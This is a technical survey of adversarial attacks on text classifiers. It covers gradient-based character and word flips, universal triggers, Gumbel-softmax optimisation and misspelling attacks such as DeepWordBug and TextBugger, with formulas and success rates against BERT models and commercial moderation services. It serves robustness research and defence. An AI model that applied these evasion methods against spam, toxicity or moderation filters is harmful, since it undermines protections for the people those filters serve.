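# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers: goals, constraints, transformations and search

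## What a text attack is made of, and why text differs from images

A text classifier is a program that gives a passage one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or not spam for an email, or one of four topics for a news story. An adversarial attack edits a passage so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still read it the same way. Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, after Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny computed changes to a picture could fool a neural network without affecting human judgement. In their survey of the early work, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) credit Robin Jia and Percy Liang with extending the idea to neural networks for text in 2017.

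A sentiment classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, labels the sentence "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Spotless" replaces "Perfect", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a software library of the same name and a way to break any attack into four components.

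The goal function tests the model's output to decide whether the attack has succeeded, which here means that the label is no longer "positive". The transformation generates candidate edits. The word "spotless" came from TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). Its transformation swaps a word for another with a similar embedding, which is a vector that represents the word. Constraints are yes-or-no tests of whether an edited text is allowed, given the original. TextFooler requires, among other things, that the new word be the same part of speech as the old one and that the whole sentence stay similar by an automatic score. The search method decides which candidates to try and which to keep. TextFooler ranks words by how much they matter to the classifier and replaces them in that order until the label changes. The model under attack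 is called the victim model, and an adversarial example is an edited input that makes it fail while meeting the constraints.

A published success rate depends on all four parts of the attack. If a new attack changes the classifier's prediction on more reviews than an old one, its search may be better or its constraints may allow more edits, and readers can't tell which from the success rate alone.

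### The attack as a search problem

Let F be the victim model, a function from texts to labels, and let x be a text to which F gives its correct label y. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a companion paper from much the same group, define an attack as a search for a text x_adv such that

G(F, x_adv) is true, and C_i(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

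G is the goal function and C_1 to C_n are the constraints. The constraints compare the edited text with the original and do not involve the victim model at all. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, add the transformation T and define the search space as every text that T can produce and that passes every constraint:

S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) is true for every j }.

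The search method then has to find a member of S(x) that satisfies G.

For a classifier, G compares the model's output with y, the label of the original text, but doesn't check whether y is still the right label for x_adv. Yoo and colleagues explicitly assume that it is. Suppose the constraints allowed "Dreadful performance by the actor". The classifier would correctly answer "negative", and G would count the attack as a success. Validity, meaning whether people would still give the edited text the original's correct label, therefore depends entirely on the constraints and whoever chose them.

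An untargeted attack on a classifier accepts any wrong label, F(x_adv) ≠ y, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, F(x_adv) = y′. If a classifier sorts news into world, sports, business and science, an untargeted attack on a sports story succeeds with any of the other three labels, whereas a targeted attack might require the label business. Zhang and colleagues point out that the distinction disappears when there are only two labels, as in most sentiment tasks. With more labels, the targeted goal is stricter because an untargeted attack can move toward the nearest decision boundary, as Roth, Gao and colleagues explain in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021). Attacks can also have goals other than a wrong label, though work on classifiers has mostly focused on changing the label, according to *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs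 via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

How an attacker can work towards the goal depends on their access to the victim model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, separates white-box from black-box attacks. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which estimate how the model's error would change with a small change to each part of the input. A single backward pass through the network gives an estimate for every possible swap. A black-box attacker can only send texts to the model, each of which is called a query, and read the output.

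Attacks differ in what the attacker learns from each query. With score-based access, which Jin and colleagues assume for TextFooler, the attacker sees the model's probabilities and can tell after each query whether an edit helped. Yoo and colleagues score a candidate x′ as 1 − F_y(x′), where F_y is the probability the model gives the correct label, so in the opening example the score rises from 0.01 to about 1. With label-only access, the attacker sees "positive" until an edit changes the label to "negative", and cannot tell before then which edits helped. Researchers are still working on this harder case, and *LBA* (2026) proposes a label-only attack for attackers who can make only a few queries. Transfer attacks need no access to the victim model. The attacker prepares the texts without any information from it and relies on different models having the same weaknesses. *SEP-Attack* (2026)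 describes this as difficult for text, partly because models differ in how they split text into tokens, the units they process.

If an attacker could try every permitted edit, there would be no need for a search method. Suppose a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes (T is a number here, and no longer the transformation). Each word then has T + 1 options, counting the option of leaving it alone, and after subtracting the one combination in which nothing changes, Yoo and colleagues arrive at

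(T + 1)^W − 1

edited texts. The five words of the opening example, with ten substitutes each, give 161,050. A sentence of 20 words gives 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20, and at a million queries a second it would take some 21 million years to try them all.

Constraints reduce this number. All the attacks in the 2020 version of the TextAttack library leave stopwords (very common words such as "by" and "the") unchanged. That leaves three words to change in the opening example, which gives 1,330 texts. But the count still grows exponentially with the number of words that remain, and the IMDB film reviews that researchers often use as test data average 215 words. So attacks rely on heuristics, which find good candidates quickly but don't guarantee finding a successful one, even if it exists. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe on that input, because a better search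 of the same space might have succeeded. Loosening a constraint enlarges S(x), so an attacker can also raise the success rate this way without improving the search.

### Why the image definition does not carry over

Valid changes are easy to define for images. A picture is an array of numbers, and the attacker adds a small perturbation η to it, so that x′ = x + η. The usual restriction, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, is a bound on the max norm, ‖η‖_∞ ≤ ε, which means that no pixel may change by more than ε. The reasoning is that a change too small to matter at any single pixel cannot turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another, so the original label still applies. If ε is small enough, people cannot see the change either. This one inequality therefore replaces several separate constraints, and a computer can check it exactly. The reasoning is an intuition rather than a theorem,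 and it fails when ε is large, but anyone can check a particular case by looking at the two pictures.

Images are also easy to search because pixel values lie on a scale with close neighbours at every point. The attacker can compute the gradient and move each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the model's error. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) notes that the standard gradient methods for images need a continuous space, which words do not form. For example, no word lies one per cent of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". Models do convert words into vectors, and an attacker can take a gradient step from one of these, but Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting point may not match any word. Gradients are still useful for guessing which whole word or letter to swap, but they do not supply the edit itself, as they do for pixels.

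Discreteness is an obstacle in any domain built from separate symbols. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) adds that nobody knows quite how to write down the constraint on an attack, a difficulty that is especially serious for language. Requiring edits to be invisible does not work, because readers can normally see a change to a text unless it only swaps characters that look alike on screen. Requiring edits to be small does not work either, because replacing a single word may change the meaning of a sentence drastically, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) warns. For example, "a good film" and "a bad film" differ by one word and deserve opposite labels.

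Measuring distance between word vectors gives text something like ε. However, ordinary embeddings place words close together when they appear in similar contexts, and this includes antonyms, such as "fast" and "slow" in an example from Roth and colleagues. Many attacks therefore use counter-fitted embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. This helps, but each word still has only one vector, so the replacement for a word with several senses can fit the wrong sense.

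Researchers have settled on allowing edits that a reader can notice, provided the sentence keeps its meaning. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) lists this among three main differences from vision, along with the discrete search space. The requirement is sensible but much harder to verify than a bound on pixels, because people judge whether two sentences mean the same and programs only approximate that judgement. Roth and colleagues wrote that automatic similarity measures were not yet close to human judgement. Five years later, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still lists meaning preservation, fluency and validity among the things an evaluation must check alongside the changed label.

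*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* reported in 2021 that image attacks could reduce accuracy to zero on almost all vision tasks, while text attacks were less successful. An image attacker only has to stay within ε, but a text attacker has to satisfy several partial requirements, each of which removes candidates. The weaker results for text attacks are therefore not enough to conclude that text models were more robust.

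### Four kinds of constraint

The attacker's goal determines what has to stay the same. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with an edit that breaks it. Every edit alters the first line of Shakespeare's Sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | An edit that breaks it |
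|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The text keeps its meaning | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The edit adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

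The "gonna" version keeps the line's meaning, but Shakespeare never used the word, which was first recorded in 1806. A reader might well suspect that someone had tampered with the text.

Few attackers need all four. Someone altering a plagiarised paper to evade a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, because the result still has to read like a real paper. An attacker who is willing to misspell words can ignore grammar and instead cap the edit distance, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate two texts. Such caps also suit researchers who want to prove a model robust, because they define exactly which texts the proof must cover. A grammar constraint would defeat the purpose of some attacks, such as one Roth and colleagues mention that imitates the errors of non-native speakers.

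Non-suspicion varies most with the setting. A sentence that looks normal in a kindergartner's homework could look odd in an academic paper. Sometimes the constraint does not apply. People who download an illegally distributed PDF may know that the uploader has altered the file and not care, as long as the content is intact.

Semantics constraints come closest to ensuring validity. If the meaning stays the same, the correct label should too, which is why most attacks include such a constraint. Morris and colleagues give a counterexample. If the task is to classify a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change while the correct label stays the same. "Perfect performance by the actress" differs in meaning from the original but is just as positive. A semantics constraint can therefore admit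 invalid texts and reject valid ones, and how often it does either depends on the task.

Each constraint is formally a yes-or-no test, but in practice most compare a score with a threshold. To check whether an edit preserves meaning, attacks commonly use a sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), to turn the original and edited sentences into vectors. They reject the edit if the vectors are less similar than the threshold requires. The attacker chooses the threshold, and Morris and colleagues found that two leading attacks often violated their own stated constraints.

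### How researchers score an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Accuracy after attack is the victim model's accuracy once every successful edit has replaced its original. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a collection of single-sentence film reviews. Because an attack only needs to work on reviews the model already classifies correctly, the success rate is the 74.5 points lost divided by the original 86.0, or 86.6%. The success rate helps when comparing victim models because it accounts for their original accuracy. A model that was poor from the start will have low accuracy after an attack even if the attack achieved little.

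The share of words changed indicates how heavily the attack edited the text. On the same reviews it was 16.7%, or three to four words in an average 20-word review. It is only a crude guide to how a reader would understand the result, since replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes one word in eight but ruins the line's meaning.

Researchers measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes to the classifier. TextFooler needed 166 per review on MR and 4,403 per article on a set of fake and genuine news stories that average 885 words. Yoo and colleagues use query counts as a stand-in for running time and argue that a realistic attacker would have to limit them. Long running times also restrict what researchers can test. When the TextAttack group ran its library's attacks on IMDB reviews, it used 100 reviews instead of the usual 1,000 because the slowest search methods would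 have taken more than four days to finish the full set.

These are all automatic counts that measure how well an attack did by its own constraints, and they would be the same even if human readers rejected every edited text.

### The TextAttack library

TextAttack is a Python package that turns the four-part division into interchangeable pieces of code. Its transformations take a text and return a list of edited texts, and its constraints mark each of those as allowed or not. The goal function scores a text and decides whether the attack is over. The search method calls on the other parts repeatedly until it succeeds or runs out of candidates. A published attack then becomes a "recipe", one choice for each slot. The library had 16 recipes in 2020, and the documentation of TextAttack now counts 24. Six of the best-known ones look like this, all with untargeted misclassification as the goal:

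| Recipe | Transformation | Main constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip (word version) | Word swaps picked by gradient | Word-vector similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| DeepWordBug | Inserting, deleting, swapping or substituting characters | Edit distance | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings | Share of words changed, language-model score, word-vector distance | Genetic algorithm |
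| TextFooler | Neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings | Word-vector distance, part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BAE | Words that BERT predicts for the gap | Part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack | Words that BERT predicts for the gap | Number of words changed, USE similarity | Greedy, by word importance |

Beam search keeps the few best candidates at each step and edits them further. A greedy search by word importance ranks words by how much the model's score changes when each is removed or masked, then replaces them one at a time, starting with the most important. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts and combines pairs of the more successful ones. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT as a masked language model, a model trained to predict a hidden word from the words around it.

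Described this way, the attacks have a good deal in common. The genetic attack and TextFooler use the same kind of embeddings to find substitute words but differ in their constraints and search, so readers cannot tell from their published success rates which difference mattered. With the library, a researcher can change one part while keeping the rest fixed, or assemble a new attack with a single command. An example in the documentation combines WordNet synonyms, a limit on edit distance, a 75% cap on the share of words changed and a greedy search.

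Reproducing old results has also shown how much the settings matter. The original genetic attack had a reported success rate of 97.0% on IMDB reviews against an LSTM, an older type of neural network. When the library's developers reran the attack, the rate was 73.0%. They had expected a lower figure because they used a later version of the attack with a stricter language-model check. But they also attacked a model of their own, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

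Two recipes can use the same constraint with very different effects. BAE and BERT-Attack both take their replacements from BERT, search greedily by word importance, and require a minimum USE similarity. In the settings listed in Morris and colleagues' TextAttack paper, that minimum is about 0.94 for BAE (on a scale where 1 means the same direction) and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. BAE therefore rejects edits that shift the sentence vector even modestly, while BERT-Attack allows nearly all edits. Because of such differences, the documentation advises against comparing recipes at their default settings, since a higher success rate might reflect a better search, a better transformation or just a more permissive search space.

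## HotFlip: changing characters with the model's gradient

An attacker who has the victim model's parameters can estimate which edits will do the most damage without trying each one. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) does this for single characters. In one of the paper's examples, a neural network labels a news story about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as world news with 57% confidence. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P makes the network label the story science and technology with 95% confidence.

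### Estimating every swap from one backward pass

A character-level classifier receives a text as a series of one-hot vectors, one for each position. Each vector has an entry for every character in the alphabet, with a 1 for the character at that position and 0 everywhere else. If the alphabet were just a, b, d and e, the letter "b" would be (0, 1, 0, 0). Replacing "b" with "d" subtracts 1 from the second entry and adds 1 to the third, so the swap, or flip, is the vector v = (0, −1, 1, 0), with zeros at every other position.

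Let J(x, y) be the model's loss on text x with correct label y. For a classifier this is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to y, so the attacker wants the loss to rise. The gradient ∇J has one value for each entry of each one-hot vector, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that entry grew slightly. The first-order approximation from calculus is then

J(x + v, y) ≈ J(x, y) + ∇J(x, y) · v.

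Only two entries of v are not zero, so the dot product reduces to a subtraction. For a flip from character a to character b at position i,

estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x_i^(b) − ∂J/∂x_i^(a),

where x_i^(b) is the entry for b at that position. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network supply all the values, and the attacker can rank every possible flip by subtracting. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the network once for each flip.

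Suppose the text is the single word "bad" and a backward pass returns these gradient values, all invented for the example:

| Position | Current letter | a | b | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | a | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | d | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Changing "a" to "e" in the second position has the highest estimate, 0.5 − (−0.6) = 1.1. But this gives "bed", and HotFlip rejects flips that produce another word in the vocabulary because they are more likely to change the meaning. The next highest estimates are 0.1 − (−0.6) = 0.7 for "bbd" and 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6 for "bab".

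These estimates can be wrong because a gradient describes very small changes, while a flip moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Suppose there are only two labels and the loss on "bad" is 0.2, which means the model gives the correct label a probability of 82%. The estimated loss for "bbd" is 0.9, or 41%, which would change the label. Running the model on "bbd" might instead give a loss of 0.5, or 61%, and the label would stay the same. Running it on "bab", which ranked lower, might give 1.4, or 25%, so an attacker who tried only the top flip would miss a successful one.

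According to Roth and colleagues, the estimate assumes that the loss is close to linear around the original text and that the effect of changing one part of the text can be calculated with the other parts held fixed. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, though attacks usually succeed anyway. An attacker can also use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one to find its actual loss.

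### Insertions, deletions and several edits

HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of flips. To turn "past" into "pas!t", the attacker changes the fourth character from "t" to "!" and the fifth from blank padding to "t". Deleting the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, because the other four letters each move one place to the left and padding fills the last position. HotFlip estimates the change in loss for the whole edit by adding the estimates for its flips. Edits with more flips have longer vectors, so HotFlip divides each edit's estimate by the length of its vector, √(2N) for N flips, to make the estimates comparable.

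To make several edits, HotFlip applies one, runs the network on the edited text and computes a new gradient before choosing the next, so each estimate reflects the earlier edits. The score for a series of edits is the sum of the estimates at each step, and beam search keeps the series with the highest scores. Measuring the exact loss of every flip instead would take L × |V| times as many forward passes, where L is the text's length in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a 200-character story and an alphabet of 70, that is 14,000 times more.

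### Results on news stories

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, which has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories in four topics. The model they attacked built a vector for each word from its characters and passed these vectors to an LSTM. They attacked a tenth of the test set with a beam width of 10 and changed at most 10% of each story's characters. The attack made the model give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. When the wrong label needed only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were flips. Trying random characters without gradients had a much lower success rate.

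The model's word vectors suggest why so few edits were enough. After HotFlip changed "local" to "loral", the five words nearest to the new vector included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". A model that reads whole words would have treated "loral" as an unknown word, but the character-level model built a vector from its spelling, which placed it near words with unrelated meanings.

The altered spelling affected people much less than it affected the model. When crowd workers labelled 600 stories, half of them altered, their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions. This is more direct evidence that the character edits are valid than a cap on edit distance is, because the workers did the same task as the model.

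HotFlip is also fast enough for adversarial training, in which developers add attacked texts to the training data as the model learns. With flips as the only edits, this lowered the attack success rate from 98.16% to 69.32% and the error rate on unaltered stories from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes lowered the success rate only to 95.63%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining weakness to the difference between the searches used in training and testing. To save time during training, they applied all the best flips from a single backward pass at once, whereas the test attack used beam search and recomputed the gradient after each flip.

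### Changing whole words

The same subtraction works for a model that reads words, where each one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary word. But a flip such as "good" to "bad" would also change the correct label, so Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to be the same part of speech and their embeddings to have a similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out changing stopwords or swapping one form of a word for another, such as "walk" for "walked".

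With these rules, HotFlip found only 41 adversarial examples for a classifier of film reviews, 2% of the test reviews that the model had labelled correctly. Some were odd. In one very negative review, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the model's prediction to positive.

In a later comparison, white-box access again did not make up for such strict constraints. Morris and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews with 77.30% accuracy. The word version of HotFlip lowered its accuracy to 64.57%, while TextFooler, which uses only the model's scores, lowered it to 2.23%. This shows that an attack with access to the gradient can be weaker than one without it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints, because the two attacks also differ in their search methods and substitute words.

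### Universal triggers

HotFlip has to start again for every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for a single phrase, called a trigger, that causes errors when an attacker adds it to any input. For a target label ỹ, they search for the trigger t_adv that minimises

E_{t∼𝒯} [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ],

which is the model's average loss on the wrong label ỹ over texts t from a dataset 𝒯, with the trigger in front of each. The attacker now wants the loss to fall, because it measures how far the model is from giving the answer the attacker has chosen.

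The search starts with a filler phrase such as "the the the". For each word in the trigger, the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of texts and estimates the effect of every possible replacement as

(e′ − e)ᵀ ∇_e L,

where e is the embedding of the current word and e′ that of the replacement. This is HotFlip's linear estimate applied to embeddings, and the lowest value is the most promising. In the attack on film reviews, the attacker takes the 20 best candidates, measures their actual loss on the batch and keeps the best one. This check matters because it corrects mistakes in the linear estimate, and considering more than one candidate greatly improved the results.

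The search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which reduced an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%. Wallace and colleagues barred words that express sentiment because adding "amazing" to a negative review might change its meaning.

Triggers were even more effective on SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Putting "nobody" before the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.49% to 0.03%, and another's from 90.88% to 0.50%, although the attackers had not used the second model's gradients. Many of the triggers were words that occur unusually often with one label in the training data, and "nobody" had the strongest association with contradiction. Choosing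 words by this association instead of by gradient worked nearly as well, with "no" reducing one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%. The triggers therefore exploited a shortcut that models learned from the dataset, which explains why they worked on several models.

Some of these may not count as adversarial examples, because the original label might no longer be correct. A reader might take "nobody" as a negation, or "sad", another successful trigger, as a detail that the first sentence does not support.

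Triggers are also easy to notice. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) generated phrases that looked natural to people and still fooled classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also seeks natural phrases because simple rules can detect the earlier, ungrammatical ones.

### Optimising a distribution over tokens

HotFlip and the trigger search both use gradients to choose between discrete edits. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), Chuan Guo, Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues instead use ordinary gradient descent to search for a probability distribution over texts. Their gradient-based distributional attack, or GBDA, keeps a table of numbers, Θ, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities, so one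 position might have a 70% chance of "film", 20% of "movie" and 10% of "picture".

The attacker can adjust these probabilities gradually, but drawing a definite token from them is still an abrupt choice with no useful gradient. GBDA therefore gives the model a blend of embeddings during the search, in this case 0.7 × "film" + 0.2 × "movie" + 0.1 × "picture". To imitate random draws, it adds noise before calculating the blend, a technique called Gumbel-softmax:

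π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T).

Here π̃_ij is the weight of token j at position i, g_ij is random noise and T is a temperature. As T approaches zero, nearly all the weight goes to one token and the blend approaches a real draw. The attacker then minimises

ℒ(Θ) = E[ℓ(π̃, y; h)] + λ_lm NLL_g(π̃) + λ_sim ρ_g(x, π̃),

where E is an average over the noise and h is the victim model.

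The first term is the adversarial loss, ℓ = max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0), where φ_k is the model's raw score for label k. It falls to zero once some wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by κ. The second term, NLL, measures how improbable the text is according to a language model g, so it penalises text that isn't fluent. The last term, ρ, is 1 minus BERTScore, a similarity measure that matches each token of the original with the closest token in the new text, using context-dependent vectors. The two λ values weight the two penalties.

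These penalties are soft constraints. They have gradients, so the search can optimise for fluency, similarity and the wrong label together. A yes-or-no test would reject a text that just misses the threshold the same way it rejects nonsense, without indicating how to improve either. But with penalties, a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a poor result on another. After optimising Θ, Guo and colleagues draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first that the model mislabels, without checking whether it meets any minimum for fluency or similarity.

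Some of their published examples show that the attack can still change a sentence's meaning. In one pair from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI, the attack replaces "no" with "varying" in the sentence "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water." The model's answer changes from contradiction to entailment. The other sentence says that concentrations should not exceed certain official values "where available", so a careful reader might well agree with the new answer.

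By the automatic measures, the attack was strong. The published results for a BERT classifier on AG News, which started at 95.1% accuracy, were:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Queries | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, white-box | 3.5% | not reported | 0.80 |
| GBDA, prepared on GPT-2 | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

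The white-box version had the lowest accuracy and the highest similarity, so by this measure its advantage did not come from changing the text more. In a separate test on restaurant and business reviews, people saw an original and an altered text and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. They were right 76.06% of the time for GBDA and 78.04% for BAE, compared with 50% for guessing. Both attacks were usually noticeable, even though GBDA had optimised for fluency.

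GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) adapted the Gumbel-softmax method to character-level edits, with penalties on changes to a word's appearance and length. Researchers later applied gradient-guided token search to generative models, and *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) describes GBDA in that setting.

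### When attackers do not have the gradient

Using gradients reduces the number of queries, but the passes through the network still take time. GBDA runs forward and backward through the victim model, the language model and the similarity model, and takes about 20 seconds per example, roughly the same as BERT-Attack.

Access is the bigger obstacle, because an outsider who submits text to a spam filter or a moderation service normally sees only its decision, or at most a score. White-box attacks are more realistic when the model's parameters are public, or when developers are testing their own model. GBDA also needs a language model that splits text into the same tokens as the victim model. For BERT, Guo and colleagues had to train one themselves.

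An outsider can instead prepare the attack using a different model. For the second row of the table, Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on GPT-2, then sent samples to BERT until it gave a wrong label. They needed only BERT's labels, but the 107 queries do not include the work on GPT-2. Both models were also trained on the same news stories, and the attack was weaker when the training data differed. With GPT-2 trained on IMDB film reviews, the attack lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews from 97.3% to 26.1%. When GPT-2 was also trained on Yelp, accuracy fell to 2.6%.

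## Misspelled words and look-alike characters

HotFlip needs the victim model's gradient to choose its character edits, but an attacker who sees only the model's scores can still find out which words matter and misspell them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, an attack that works this way. In one example, an LSTM gives a spam score of 1.00 to an email about refinancing to "save thousands". Changing "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands" lowers the score to 0.14, so the model classifies the email as genuine.

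### How DeepWordBug works

DeepWordBug makes small edits to words in order of importance, starting with the most important. In the simplest version, a word's importance is how far the probability of the original label falls when the attack replaces the word with the model's token for unknown words. The attack can change "Computer" to "Comptuer" (swapping neighbouring letters), "Computnr" (substitution), "Compter" (deletion) or "Comnputer" (insertion). It stops when the total edit distance reaches a limit. It doesn't query the model again after each edit, which keeps the number of queries roughly proportional to the length of the text, but it may alter more words than it needs to.

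A word-level classifier looks up each word in a dictionary and gives every missing word the same "unknown" vector. There are about 8 billion possible seven-letter strings, but a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, so a typo rarely produces another known word. The vector for "thuosands" therefore has no connection to the one for "thousands", though a human reader recovers the word from its remaining letters and the surrounding sentence. In a psychology experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, swapped letters slowed reading by only about 11%.

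Models such as BERT split words that aren't in their vocabulary into smaller pieces that are, but this doesn't correct misspellings. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the multilingual version of BERT has a single token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". The model then has to infer the meaning from two pieces that appeared mostly in other words during training.

Gao and colleagues tested DeepWordBug on eight datasets with a distance limit of 30. On Amazon product reviews, it lowered the accuracy of an LSTM that read whole words from 95.5% to 40.7%. Misspelling randomly chosen words lowered it only to 93.9%, so nearly all of the drop came from the choice of words. Choosing words by the size of the gradient, which requires white-box access, lowered accuracy only to 86.9%. On average across the eight datasets, DeepWordBug removed 63% of the LSTM's original accuracy and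 49% of the accuracy of a network that read single characters.

The unknown token can also favour one label. In a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, about 70% of unknown tokens occurred in spam. DeepWordBug was therefore better at making genuine emails look like spam than at the spammer's goal of getting spam past the filter.

### Edit distance as a constraint

The edit distance that DeepWordBug limits is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the fewest single-character edits needed. A program computes it by comparing longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other, then

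D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the two newest letters match and 1 if they don't. The three options are to delete a letter, insert one, or keep or substitute one. For "film" and the misspelling "flim", the values are:

| | (nothing) | f | l | i | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| i | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
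| l | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bottom right corner shows that the distance between the whole words is 2. In DeepWordBug, a swap adds twice as much distance as any other edit, although a typist can make one in a single slip. Swaps therefore did worse against the LSTM than the other edits under the same distance limit. Those edits performed about equally well because they all produced the same unknown token.

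As with whole-word edits, a small change can alter the meaning, since "not" and "now" differ by one letter. The limit on edits also has to suit the length of the text. Thirty one-letter edits can alter about a third of the words in an average Amazon review (83 words), but nearly three quarters of those in an average AG News story (41 words). One altered email printed by Gao and colleagues begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an", which a reader can decipher but is unlikely to mistake for normal writing. They argue that most readers would understand such texts, but did not test this with people.

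### TextBugger and commercial services

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combines character edits with word replacements. For each important word, the attack tries five changes and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. "Foolish" can become "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" (with a zero) or "silly", which is one of its five nearest neighbours in an ordinary word embedding. The attack also requires a USE similarity of at least 0.8 between the original and edited texts. To save queries on long documents, it scores whole sentences first and starts with the words in the most influential ones.

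Li and colleagues attacked commercial services. In one film review, they put a space in "weak" and a look-alike character in both "unfortunately" and "terrible". This changed the output of Amazon's sentiment service from 100% negative to 89% positive. The table gives attack success rates for IMDB film reviews, except in the last row, which is for toxic comment detection.

| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed | TextBugger after spelling correction |
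|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Google Cloud | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| Google Perspective | 33.5% | 60.1% | 5.6% | 35.6% |

TextBugger succeeded more often than DeepWordBug while changing fewer words than DeepWordBug's fixed 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this to picking the best of the five changes, whereas DeepWordBug picked one at random. But TextBugger could also replace words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

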